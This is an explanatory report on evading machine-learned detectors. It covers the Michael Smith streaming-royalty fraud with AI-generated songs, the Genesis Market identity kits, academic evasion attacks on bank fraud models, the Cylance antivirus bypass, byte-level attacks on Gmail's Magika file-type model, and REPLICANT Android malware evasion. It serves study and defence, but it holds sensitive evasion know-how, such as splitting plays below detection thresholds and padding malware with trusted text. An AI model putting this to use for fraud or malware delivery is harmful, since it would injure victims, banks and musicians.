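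A service can also count plays per account, and Smith was more vulnerable to this check. At 636 plays a day, an account starts a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Prosecutors did not explain why this check failed to stop him. One possible reason is that some honest accounts look similar, such as one used by a café that plays music from morning to closing time.

Smith described his operation in a 2017 email. He had 52 accounts with cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet, and ran 20 streaming accounts on each, or 1,040 in all. At 636 plays a day each, the streaming accounts could produce 661,440 plays and $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He had no machine-made songs yet, so the song counts in this table are hypothetical.

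| Songs | Plays per song per day | Royalties per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 661,440 | $3,307 |
| 100 | 6,614 | $3,307 |
| 10,000 | 66 | $3,307 |
| 100,000 | 7 | $3,307 |

Hundreds of thousands of daily plays for one unknown song would stand out immediately, while 66 a day could come from a few dozen fans of a local band.

The offender spreads his plays evenly across his songs and stays hidden as long as each song gets fewer daily plays than the detector's threshold. He therefore needs more songs than his total daily plays divided by that threshold. With about 661,400 plays a day, he needs 662 songs if the service reviews any little-known song that reaches 1,000 daily plays. If the service cuts the threshold to 100, he needs 6,615 songs, but many more honest musicians also come under review.

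This calculation is the same whether a programmer chose the threshold or a training procedure fitted it to data. A learned detector can combine hundreds of features of a song, but if it scores each song separately, those features don't include the total across all of Smith's songs. The court records don't show how much of the services' fraud detection was learned.

Prosecutors overstated the effect of spreading plays across many songs. They wrote in the indictment that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean each song was streamed only "a couple of times". With 50,000 songs, the average is 20,000 plays per song, or about 11 a day over five years. A detector that looked only for sudden peaks would miss this, but one that also looked at lifetime totals would have more evidence.

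### What cheap music changed

Detection worked reasonably well while Smith had few songs. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services, warned him that one song matched the usual pattern of streaming abuse. That October the same distributor received reports from several services and planned to withdraw all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service also concluded that he was cheating, and he denied it, referring to "my two albums".

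Smith learned about the limit from these warnings and removals, as any attacker with black-box access learns from refusals. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in May 2019. He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither brought him enough songs.

In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming revenue. At the minimum fee, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. At half a cent per play and 66 plays a day, a $2 song earns back its cost after 400 plays, or six days. A song that cost $500 to record would need 100,000 plays, or more than four years.

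Generated music therefore made a familiar evasion practical for Smith on a large scale. By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000 a month and asking for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more". The songs did not have to appeal to listeners, and the supplier called them "instant music". They arrived under file names of random letters and numbers, and Smith then generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calorie Event". In 2020 the supplier wrote that the songs had become 10 to 20 times better and could include vocals, which prosecutors said made detection less likely.

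### Judging accounts together

Spreading plays over more songs does not reduce the owner's total. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that Smith's accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, which is about 2.6 million a day. Spread over 200,000 songs, that would be only 13 plays per song a day, but a service that added up plays by owner would see all 2.6 million. To divide that total, an offender needs more people or companies to receive the royalties, each with a bank account, and therefore has to get past the identity checks described earlier.

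The accounts also had payment details in common. Smith got debit cards from a company that normally supplies them to businesses for their employees, and he gave it dozens of invented names. If his 10,000 accounts were in family plans of six, many of the roughly 1,700 plans probably shared a cardholder's name. Even where the names differed, it is unusual for so many families to pay with corporate cards from one provider. The accounts could also be detected by their timing, because software that plays music continuously leaves no gaps for sleep or work. One such account might belong to a café, but a thousand of them playing the same unknown artists would be hard to explain innocently.

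Overlapping playlists may be the most useful signal. If two accounts each play 636 different songs a day, picked at random from the same 10,000, they will share about 40 a day on average (636 × 636 / 10,000). Two people picking the same way from ten million little-known songs would almost never share one. Smith could have reduced the daily overlap to four by using 100,000 songs. But the overlap grows with the square of the observation time, so if neither account repeated a song, they would share about 200 after a week.

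An offender could avoid this overlap by giving each account its own songs. With 10,000 songs and 1,040 accounts, each account would get about ten, and every song would have a single listener who played it 66 times a day. The offender could instead have the accounts play popular music as cover, but those plays would earn the offender nothing.

Honest accounts form groups too. Families share a card, students in one residence share an internet address, and fans of a small genre play the same obscure songs. A service that blocked every such group would lose real customers, so it has to look for several signals at once. Hijacked accounts make this harder, because each has its real owner's payment details and a history of normal listening. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* lists hijacking among the common methods and describes prevention efforts as having "varying degrees of success".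 The office opened an inquiry the day after Smith's sentencing. One of its questions is how effectively services and distributors detect artificial plays (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*).

### How the payments stopped

In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that collects songwriters' royalties from American streaming services, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. Prosecutors have not said how the MLC detected him. It receives data from many services, so it was well placed to see his total across them.

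The replies from Smith's side suggest that the MLC suspected his songs were not written by a person. One representative explained how Smith could compose and record so quickly, and in another message his side insisted that his works were "human-authored". The huge number of songs had kept the plays on each one low, but that number had apparently become suspicious in itself.

In the five years after the first distributor's warning, Smith denied everything and dealt with at least two other distributors. In the same month that the MLC confronted him, he promised one of them that he would not fake plays. A shared record of earlier warnings might have stopped him sooner, even without a better detector.

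### Deezer's figures

The French streaming service Deezer has measured machine-made music since early 2025, when it introduced software to recognise it. The 2025 figures below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) and ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The ChannelNews article also gives the spring 2026 figures. The January 2026 figures come from a company statement, Deezer (2026), the July share from Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, and the October count from Chris (2026), *Deezer*.

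| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| Spring 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| July 2026 | not given | 50% |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | not given |

AI-generated tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of plays on Deezer in September 2025 and between 1 and 3 percent in 2026. Deezer at first wondered whether the songs belonged to a new niche genre, according to Michigan Public (2025). It removed them from its playlists to see how many people sought them out, and found that about 70 percent of their plays were fraudulent. Deezer later put the share at up to 85 percent for 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue.

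The 85 percent figure is from the worst month, and it includes only the fraud that Deezer detected. Deezer's own policy may also have raised it. If the service stops recommending a song, genuine plays fall, so the fraudulent share rises even if the number of fake plays stays the same. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells its software for recognising AI music.

Recognising AI music would not stop most of the fraud on Deezer. If AI-generated tracks made up 3 percent of all plays and 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent, fake plays of AI music would make up about 2.6 percent of all plays. Deezer detected fraud in 8 percent of all plays, so at least two thirds of the fake plays it detected went to music it had not identified as fully AI-generated.

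## Payment fraud that imitates the real customer

A thief who wants to spend from someone else's bank account has to make the payment look as if that particular customer made it. This is harder than inventing listeners, as Michael Smith did for his streaming accounts. From March 2018 until police closed it in April 2023, a website called Genesis Market sold material for imitating customers in this way.

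The marketplace got its stock from malware on victims' computers. For each infected computer, it sold a package of saved logins, stored form data, cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning browser) and a device fingerprint, the combination of browser and system details that distinguishes one computer from another. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) gives prices from $0.70 to several hundred dollars. The most expensive packages gave access to victims' online bank accounts.

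A correct password from an unknown computer in another country would still look suspicious, so Genesis also gave buyers a browser that imitated the victim's. According to Europol, this browser let buyers into accounts without triggering checks for a new location, browser or operating system. Many websites also treat a cookie as proof that the user has already logged in, so a buyer with a valid one might not need the password. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) warns that such cookies often stay valid for a long time.

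Europol counted 119 arrests and 208 property searches in a 17-country operation against an online market for stolen account credentials. Eurojust's *Online market selling stolen account credentials to criminals worldwide taken down* (2023) gives more than 100 arrests in 13 countries, probably because some participating countries made no arrests that day. The market listed over two million people's identities when it closed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the stolen data at 80 million logins from 1.5 million computers, or about 53 per computer.

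The seizure is good evidence of what Genesis sold, but weaker evidence of how often buyers used it successfully. An arrest does not prove guilt, and the agencies did not count how many purchases from Genesis led to a payment that the bank approved.

The trade in stolen data continued after the seizure. About three months later, an account speaking for the operators announced that they had sold what was left of the platform, The Record reported. The main competitor, Russian Market, stopped listing new stolen data immediately after the police action, but the security company Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 packages for sale there in the first half of 2025. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a move towards smaller, specialised markets for bank accounts, card data and tools that bypass one-time passwords.

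The malware that supplies these markets is just as persistent. Police dismantled servers of the password stealer StealC in June 2026, but its operators rebuilt the network, and police took down more than 100 servers in November. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that investigators found 6.4 million logins that StealC and two other programs had stolen from over 40,000 victims, but arrested nobody.

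### What a payment score uses

A bank scores the risk of a payment by comparing it with the customer's habits. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), lists typical features used in this comparison. Some, such as the amount, the time of day and the recipient's country, come directly from the payment. The bank computes others, called aggregated features, from past payments. These include how many payments the customer made in the last hour, day, week or month, their total value, and whether the recipient or internet address is new.

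| Information in the score | What a thief needs to change it |
|---|---|
| Amount and time | Nothing, since the thief chooses both |
| Apparent location | A rented internet connection near the victim |
| Device and cookies | Data stolen from the victim's computer |
| Fit with usual spending | A view of the victim's recent payments |
| Whether the recipient is new | An earlier payment to the same account, which is itself a risk |
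| The customer's past payments | Out of reach |
| Recent fraud at the shop or terminal | Out of reach, and usually invisible |

Criminals can now easily imitate a customer's location by hiring or hijacking residential proxies, which are home devices that pass on other people's traffic. The invented bank described earlier scored only the amount, device and address, so a Genesis package and a proxy would have defeated it.

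Aggregated features are harder to control because they change together. Suppose a customer made 11 payments last month, totalling 880 euros. If a thief adds a payment of x euros, the count becomes 12, the total 880 + x and the average (880 + x) / 12. An attack method designed for images, which adjusts every number separately, might produce a count of 12, a total of 3,380 euros and an average of 80. No added payment can give these values, because 12 payments averaging 80 euros total 960. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, names such links as one of the main obstacles in attacks on tabular data, along with features that nobody can change and values that cannot exist.

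### Evasion tested on a bank's own payments

Carminati and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano avoided this obstacle by searching among payments a thief could make. They had about a million real payments from one banking group, split into a set from 2012–13 and another from 2014–15. Neither set contained fraud, so they added artificial frauds designed with the help of banking experts, then trained detectors on the newer set.

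The simulated attacker trains a surrogate model on some bank data and obtains a month of the victim's payments, 18 on average. The attacker then chooses an amount, looks for a time when the payment would fit the victim's recent pattern, and tests the payment on the surrogate. The attacker drops the payment if the surrogate classifies it as fraud and otherwise submits it to the bank.

In the black-box test, the attacker had only the older data and knew nothing about the detector. The table shows results for two strategies, one with 20 planned payments of €2,500 per victim and one with 5 of €15,000. "Passed" is the average share of submitted frauds that the detector missed, and "caught" is the share of victims for whom it flagged the attack.

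| Detector | 20 × €2,500: passed | Caught | 5 × €15,000: passed | Caught | Money taken with 5 × €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% | €8.1 million |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% | €14.0 million |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% | €13.4 million |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% | €16.2 million |
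| Hybrid trained with analysts' feedback | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% | €11.8 million |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% | €11.7 million |

The study's summary gives evasion rates of 60 to 100 percent, but the hybrid's rates were below that range in two tests, at 54 and 45 percent.

Although splitting the plays protected Smith's songs, splitting a theft made this attacker easier for most of the detectors to catch, because all the payments were charged to one customer. If each payment passes independently with probability p, the chance that n payments all pass is pⁿ. With p = 0.62, five payments all pass about 9 percent of the time and 20 payments almost never do. The simulated attacker did better than this formula predicts, evading the random forest on 32 percent of victims with the larger payments and 7 percent with the smaller ones. One reason is that the surrogate filtered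 out many of the planned payments.

Carminati and colleagues conclude that an attacker's best strategy is to make a few large payments. Their set-up exaggerates the advantage, because the attacker tried to steal €24 million with large payments but only €4 million with small ones. Against the random forest, the attacker stole 34 percent of the target amount with large payments and 16 percent with small ones. Large payments therefore still worked better against that detector, but by a much smaller margin than the total amounts stolen suggest.

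Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped surprisingly little. Against the neural network, 85 to 89 percent of frauds passed in the black-box test, and 85 to 93 percent passed when the attacker also knew which features the bank used. An attacker who knew everything about the system was never caught, because they submitted only payments certain to pass. Against the random forest, however, this attacker submitted only 32 percent of the planned frauds, compared with 70 percent for the black-box attacker, and took slightly less money with large payments (€7.7 million).

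These results probably overstate the danger to a modern bank. The data are more than ten years old, the surrogate was trained on data from the same bank's customers, and the detectors were not retrained during the attack. Banksealer's result is weak evidence about evasion, because with the settings the bank's analysts had left, it found only 11.5 percent of the artificial frauds before anyone tried to evade it. Carminati and colleagues consider the attack hard to carry out, since banks guard their data closely and a thief targeting a bank that uses a random forest will probably be noticed.

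### Why a stolen card allows fewer attempts

The Milan attacker can read the victim's payment history. That is realistic for a Genesis buyer who has logged in to the victim's bank, but not for a thief who has only a card number.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes several obstacles for a thief trying to learn which payments a bank's fraud model will approve. Each card costs the thief money and allows few trials. Even an approval doesn't show that the payment escaped detection, because investigators may review it later and block the card. The same purchase can pass on one card and fail on another with a different history, and the bank may update its model before the thief has learned much about it.

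With unlimited cards, a thief could use each one once and avoid most of these problems. Lunghi and colleagues therefore ask how many cards an attacker would need to become a realistic threat. According to Europol, criminals also generate valid card numbers from publicly known bank prefixes, but a guessed number gives them neither access to the owner's device nor knowledge of the owner's spending habits.

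### An attacker that learns by trial

Two years later, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, simulated a thief who starts with no payment data. The thief's program uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards. It divides a payment's features into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but cannot change, and those the thief cannot see. For each payment, it chooses values for the features the thief controls and receives a reward of 1 if the detector approves the payment or 0 if not. It then adjusts its choices to make approval more likely.

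Learning costs money, so the program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating one that works. The researchers therefore counted every attempt from the start, including failures. For comparison, they simulated a thief who has a sample of mostly genuine payments and imitates typical ones. In the table, "histories hidden" means the attacker can neither see nor set the features computed from the customer's and the terminal's past. The real payments are card transactions that Europeans made in September 2013. A quarter of their features were fixed and half were hidden.

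| Data and detector | Passed, first 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Imitating typical payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features controlled, random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, histories hidden, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, histories hidden, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
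| Real payments, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The attacker's success depended heavily on the detector. On the simulated data, the random forest missed 18 percent of ordinary fraud and the neural network missed 19 percent. With histories hidden, the learning attacker got 97 percent of its frauds past the neural network but only 28 percent past the random forest, not much more than a thief who made no effort to evade detection. A bank that compared the two detectors only on past fraud would have no reason to prefer the random forest, even though it was safer.

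In the simulation, a refused payment also blocks the card. With histories hidden, the attacker would lose about 228 cards in the first 300 attempts against the random forest, but only about 60 against the neural network.

Several simplifications favour the attacker. The program receives the result of every payment immediately, the detector never changes, and the thief has unlimited attempts. The researchers also trained the detectors on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, which is far from the proportions at a real bank. The real card data had been transformed in a way that removed the meaning of most columns, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled. Lunghi and colleagues say the program is no immediate threat to any real system.

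### Whether criminals already optimise their payments

Biometric Update, reporting on Europol's 2025 assessment, says that AI can use adversarial learning to create fake device fingerprints and so get past two-factor authentication. This is close to a claim that criminals already use such methods, but it describes only a capability and identifies no affected bank or loss.

Other evidence suggests that fraudsters use simpler methods. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. Genesis buyers did imitate the customer, but they bought a copy of a real device, so they did not need to calculate which fingerprint would score best. *FraudBench* (2026) cites the industry's Nilson Report for worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024, but that total covers every method of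 fraud, so it does not show which methods criminals used.

The academic attacks are still experiments, and some give the attacker data that a thief would struggle to get. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), for example, develops its attack using full access to a logistic regression model, then tests it on a random forest trained on the same dataset.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that criminals don't optimise their payments. Lunghi and colleagues say that confidentiality keeps fraud researchers from sharing results. A bank that described a successful evasion would also tell other thieves what worked. In many cases the bank may not know that a payment was optimised. When a customer disputes a payment, the bank learns that its model missed a fraud, but it can't tell from its records whether a program chose the amount or the thief guessed it.

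### Defences and the customers they block

Every defence has to be weighed against the honest payments it stops. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the bank's loss if it approves a fraud, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer, such as a helpdesk call or a lost account. Refusing is cheaper on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (L + C)

If refusing an honest customer costs the bank 15 euros, it should refuse a 600-euro payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 2.4 percent. At that threshold, it turns away 40 honest customers for every thief. For a 20-euro payment the threshold rises to 43 percent. This gives thieves a reason to keep payments small, so banks have reason to track the number of small payments.

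Staff time also limits how many payments a bank can inspect. Carminati and colleagues assumed a limit of about 1 percent. In validation, before the evasion attacks, 29 percent of the payments that the random forest flagged were legitimate, compared with 66 percent for logistic regression and about 91 percent for Banksealer. Those figures depend on a fraud rate close to 1 percent. If fraud were rarer, a larger share of the flagged payments would be legitimate.

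Features that thieves cannot control can improve this balance. When the simulated thief who imitated typical payments could no longer control the customer's and terminal's histories, the success rate against the random forest fell from 86 to 26 percent. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying how to train detectors to rely more on features that thieves cannot see or change. Relying on payment history burdens new customers, who have none, and customers whose habits change for innocent reasons, such as buying a car or travelling abroad. It also gives weaker protection if the thief has logged in to the account and can read the past payments.

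A bank can make probing less informative by delaying its answer, for example by holding a payment until an investigator has reviewed it, though honest customers then wait too. It can also refuse some acceptable payments at random. Suppose an attacker looks for the threshold with seven trial payments, four of which should pass. If the bank refuses one acceptable payment in ten, the attacker gets at least one misleading answer in 34 percent of searches. At that rate, a bank with a million payments a day would refuse almost 100,000 acceptable ones. Restricting the random refusals to the 2 percent of payments nearest the threshold would cut that to about 2,000, but would mislead the attacker only in the last steps of the search.

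Limits on attempts are less disruptive. A bank can freeze a card after a few refusals, which mostly inconveniences people who mistype their details or whose card fails for technical reasons. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts across many cards. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which is about online models in general, covers attackers who hide test queries among ordinary ones or divide them among several accounts. The bank then has to link attempts across cards, for example by device or recipient, which carries the same risk to honest groups as in music streaming.

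Regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge of the model outdated, but it also adds undetected frauds to the training data as honest payments. Attackers can use this to poison the model, an attack that Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested on bank models in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Adversarial training reduces accuracy, and Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will stop more honest customers, or miss more ordinary fraud, for little benefit.

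A bank can ask the customer to confirm a doubtful payment with a one-time code instead of refusing it. This lowers C, because an honest customer loses half a minute but keeps the purchase, so the bank can question many more payments. However, criminals then attack the code instead of the score, and the specialised markets that followed Genesis already sell tools for getting past one-time passwords.

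## Malware that passes a learned detector

Someone who wants to get malware past an antivirus program can buy a copy and test files on it at home for as long as necessary, whereas a card thief gets only a few attempts before the bank blocks the card. In 2019 two researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber tested CylancePROTECT this way. The antivirus product, from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, relied on a neural network. They found that adding text from a popular game to a malicious program was usually enough to make the network classify it as harmless.

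### Text from a trusted game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance's malware detector measured 7,000 features of a program file and combined them into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Many features were hard to change without damaging the program. Others depended only on the text inside the file, and text can be added without affecting how the program runs. The detector also had a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of harmless programs, including an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game after blocking it by mistake, so the game's text might raise a file's score a lot.

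They tried this on a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, and its score rose from −852 to +999. The ten most common malware programs of May 2019 also passed. In a larger test, the researchers added the text several times to each of 384 malicious files, and 340 (88.5 percent) passed. The work took about a week, including the write-up, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

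An additive score makes this possible. Suppose a detector adds points for suspicious signs, subtracts points for reassuring ones and blocks any file with a total above zero. A password stealer gets 6 points for the way it reads other programs' memory. If each reassuring phrase subtracts half a point, 13 phrases bring the total to −0.5 and the file passes, although the program still steals passwords. Spammers exploited the same weakness by padding their messages with innocent words. Cylance's network was more complicated, with three rounds of weighted sums, each followed by a function that limited the results to a fixed range, but enough reassuring text could still outweigh the suspicious signs.

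If a detector never subtracted points, attackers could not lower a program's score by adding text, but the detector would also lose the evidence that clears legitimate programs. Backup programs and ransomware both read thousands of files in a few minutes, for example, and a detector may need signs that a program is harmless to tell them apart.

Other companies' detectors had the same weakness as Cylance's. William Fleshman won a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON the same year by adding plain text to malicious programs, achieving a 100 percent evasion rate, according to CrowdStrike, a Cylance competitor.

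BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and within days announced three changes. The software that reads files would check for manipulated features, the model would detect when a few features carried disproportionate weight, and the company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives the reported success rate as about 85 percent and Cylance's figure as 50 percent. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can test files before sending them and discard those that fail.

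Evidence that the repair worked is mixed. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the testing company SE Labs altered common malware in similar ways and that the updated product detected every version. BlackBerry had requested the test and didn't state in its announcement how many files SE Labs used. A day later, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it couldn't check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the changes to stop the published text from working but thought other manipulation of the remaining features was "almost certainly" still possible.

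Skylight had published the bypass without warning BlackBerry. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) contrasted this with the usual practice of telling the affected company first. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. This is right in a narrow sense, because the code did what its programmers intended and the error was in the rule the network had learned.

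### The model in front of Gmail's scanners

Gmail checks attachments in stages, because running every scanner on every file would be slow and expensive. A fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type, such as a PDF document or Windows program, and sends the file to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network that Google trained to recognise 113 file types, does part of this routing. To save time, it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end.

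Magika identifies a file's type so that the file can be sent to the right scanner, but it doesn't judge whether the file is dangerous. If it gets the type wrong, malware can go undetected, because a scanner for Windows programs is not designed to find the harmful parts of a PDF. Suppose the right scanner misses 5 percent of malicious files and the wrong one misses 90 percent. If Magika sends 2 percent of malicious files to the wrong scanner, the system misses 6.7 percent of them (0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 90). If an attacker can raise that 2 percent to 90 percent, the system misses 81.5 percent, although neither scanner has become worse.

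Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this weakness with the Gmail team's permission. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same model, so the researchers could calculate on their own copy which bytes most influenced its output. They worked with 1,130 files, ten of each type, and then with seven common formats in which the altered file had to remain usable.

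| Model and attacker | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, attacker has an exact copy | 5 | 90% |
| The same, but altered files must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained model, attacker has one surrogate | 10 | 35% |
| Deployed defence, attacker has hundreds of surrogates | 50 | 20% |

With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack on the published model succeeded on every file in all seven formats. Thirteen bytes are negligible in a file of several megabytes but make up almost 1 percent of what Magika reads.

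The 90 percent figure refers to files that Magika misidentified, not malware that Gmail delivered. For the complete system, Nasr and colleagues describe one successful delivery, a malicious PDF sent to a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and they had to mislead an older file-type checker as well as Magika. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail otherwise used it to choose the scanner. The file still opened on Ubuntu Linux without its extension, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it before it would open.

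Google has since changed the model that Gmail uses. The new version scrambles the 1,536 bytes before the network reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Full AES encryption takes at least ten rounds and produces output that looks random, so a network could learn very little from it. One round leaves enough of the pattern for a network trained on scrambled files to recognise their types. An attacker without the key can't calculate what a change to the file will look like after scrambling. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

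Simpler defences had failed against a persistent attacker. Retraining the model from a different random starting point cut the success rate of ten-byte changes to 35 percent, but an attacker could regain most of the lost success by training more surrogate models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Having the detector read secretly chosen parts of each file also helped, but with enough surrogates, up to about 4,000, the attack again succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

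In the invented example, a router that fails 20 percent of the time would make the system miss 22 percent of malware, so even the improved figure would matter if attackers could reach it easily. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of difficulty, because nobody inspects an attachment byte by byte, and an attacker who can change a thousand bytes has no reason to stop at 50. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and found that large numbers of random changes could still mislead the defended model. They claim only that the defence removes the advantage attackers had gained from the published copy, not that it protects against someone who obtains the key or can submit a very large number of test files.

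### Why altered malware must still run

Changing a few bytes may make a program crash, so the researchers in the Gmail study changed only parts of a file that the software opening it ignores, such as comments. This restriction raised the number of bytes they had to change from 5 to 13, but it was not a serious obstacle, because most common formats have room for more than a thousand such bytes near the beginning.

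The condition is harder to meet when a detector reads a list of features computed from the program, because these features change together. Suppose a file has a million bytes, 20 percent of them zeros, and the detector's features include the file's size and the share of each possible byte value. Raising only the share of zeros to 40 percent would make the shares add up to 120 percent, which is impossible in a real file. An attacker could reach 40 percent by adding 333,333 zeros, but the file would grow by a third and the share of every other byte value would fall by a quarter, and the detector might react to those changes too.

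*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the established name for this difficulty, the inverse mapping problem, and takes its examples from Android apps. A typical Android malware detector records whether an app has each of thousands of properties, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. To change a 0 to a 1, an attacker has to add real code or request another permission, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. For example, an app that steals login codes from text messages needs permission to read those messages.

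Earlier research set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must keep its harmful function, it should look plausible to a person who examines it, and the changes must survive any cleaning the detector does before analysis.

Many experiments meet these conditions only in part. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of Windows malware files so that they would evade EMBER, a detector that researchers have used as a benchmark since 2018. In one of their two collections, EMBER detected 18,750 of the original files but missed altered versions of 18,441 of them. They did not check whether the altered programs still ran. They did find and replace more than 2,000 files for which one tool had returned the same output for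 different programs, so a tool designed to preserve a program's function may sometimes fail.

EMBER was also easy to evade. It had missed more than half of the original files in that collection. A newer version detected 97.6 percent of them and was harder to evade. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study resisted the altered files well.

### An attacker that learns which code to add

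REPLICANT avoids the inverse mapping problem by using only changes that have a counterpart in a real app. It transplants code into a malicious app from a stock of several thousand fragments taken from harmless Android apps. Because REPLICANT only adds code, the malicious app should keep its original functions.

Like the simulated card thief described earlier, REPLICANT learns from rewards. At each step it either chooses another fragment to add or submits the app to the detector, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless". It loses one point for each fragment and each detection, but gains enough for an app that passes to outweigh all the losses. REPLICANT first trains on a surrogate, learning a rule for choosing the next step (a policy), then uses that policy against the real target. It may submit each app up to 20 times.

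McFadden and colleagues combined seven kinds of detector, three lists of features and two training years to get 42 possible surrogates and 42 possible targets, or 1,764 pairs. The table compares REPLICANT with three earlier attacks and with a program that made the same kinds of choice at random. In the "similar surrogate" column, the surrogate had the same design, features and training year as the target, but different training data.

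| Attack | Passed, similar surrogate | Passed, all pairs | Average submissions, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Random choices already got 59.4 percent of the malware through, and learning added about 19 percentage points. Most of the attack's success therefore came from having a supply of harmless code and being allowed 20 tries. Reacting to refusals also mattered. When the researchers simply submitted apps that had fooled the surrogate to the target, only 43.3 percent passed.

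REPLICANT was a test, and its figures apply to detectors that examine an app without running it. The researchers worked out in advance how each fragment would change the features, then used this to calculate the results. They excluded fragments that would conflict with each other, but still assumed that an app with many transplanted pieces would work as expected. They used the same fragments for every attack they compared, so a criminal with a better or worse supply would get different results.

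### Packing and checking before release

Criminals can also use a cruder method, packing, to hide features they can't change. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. A scanner that examines the file beforehand finds mainly the wrapper. Honest companies also pack software to save space or discourage copying, so blocking every packed file would cause many false alarms. Košťál and Jureček recount that in an early experiment with a learning attacker, packing with a free, widely used program was the most consistently effective change available.

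Criminals can pay a service to pack malware to hide it from antivirus software, which they call "crypting". They can also pay to check the result against many antivirus products before sending it to a victim. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized the checking service AVCheck and three crypting sites, as The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reported. ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* calls AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. According to the US Justice Department, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), criminals can make malware undetectable by using crypting and checking services together.

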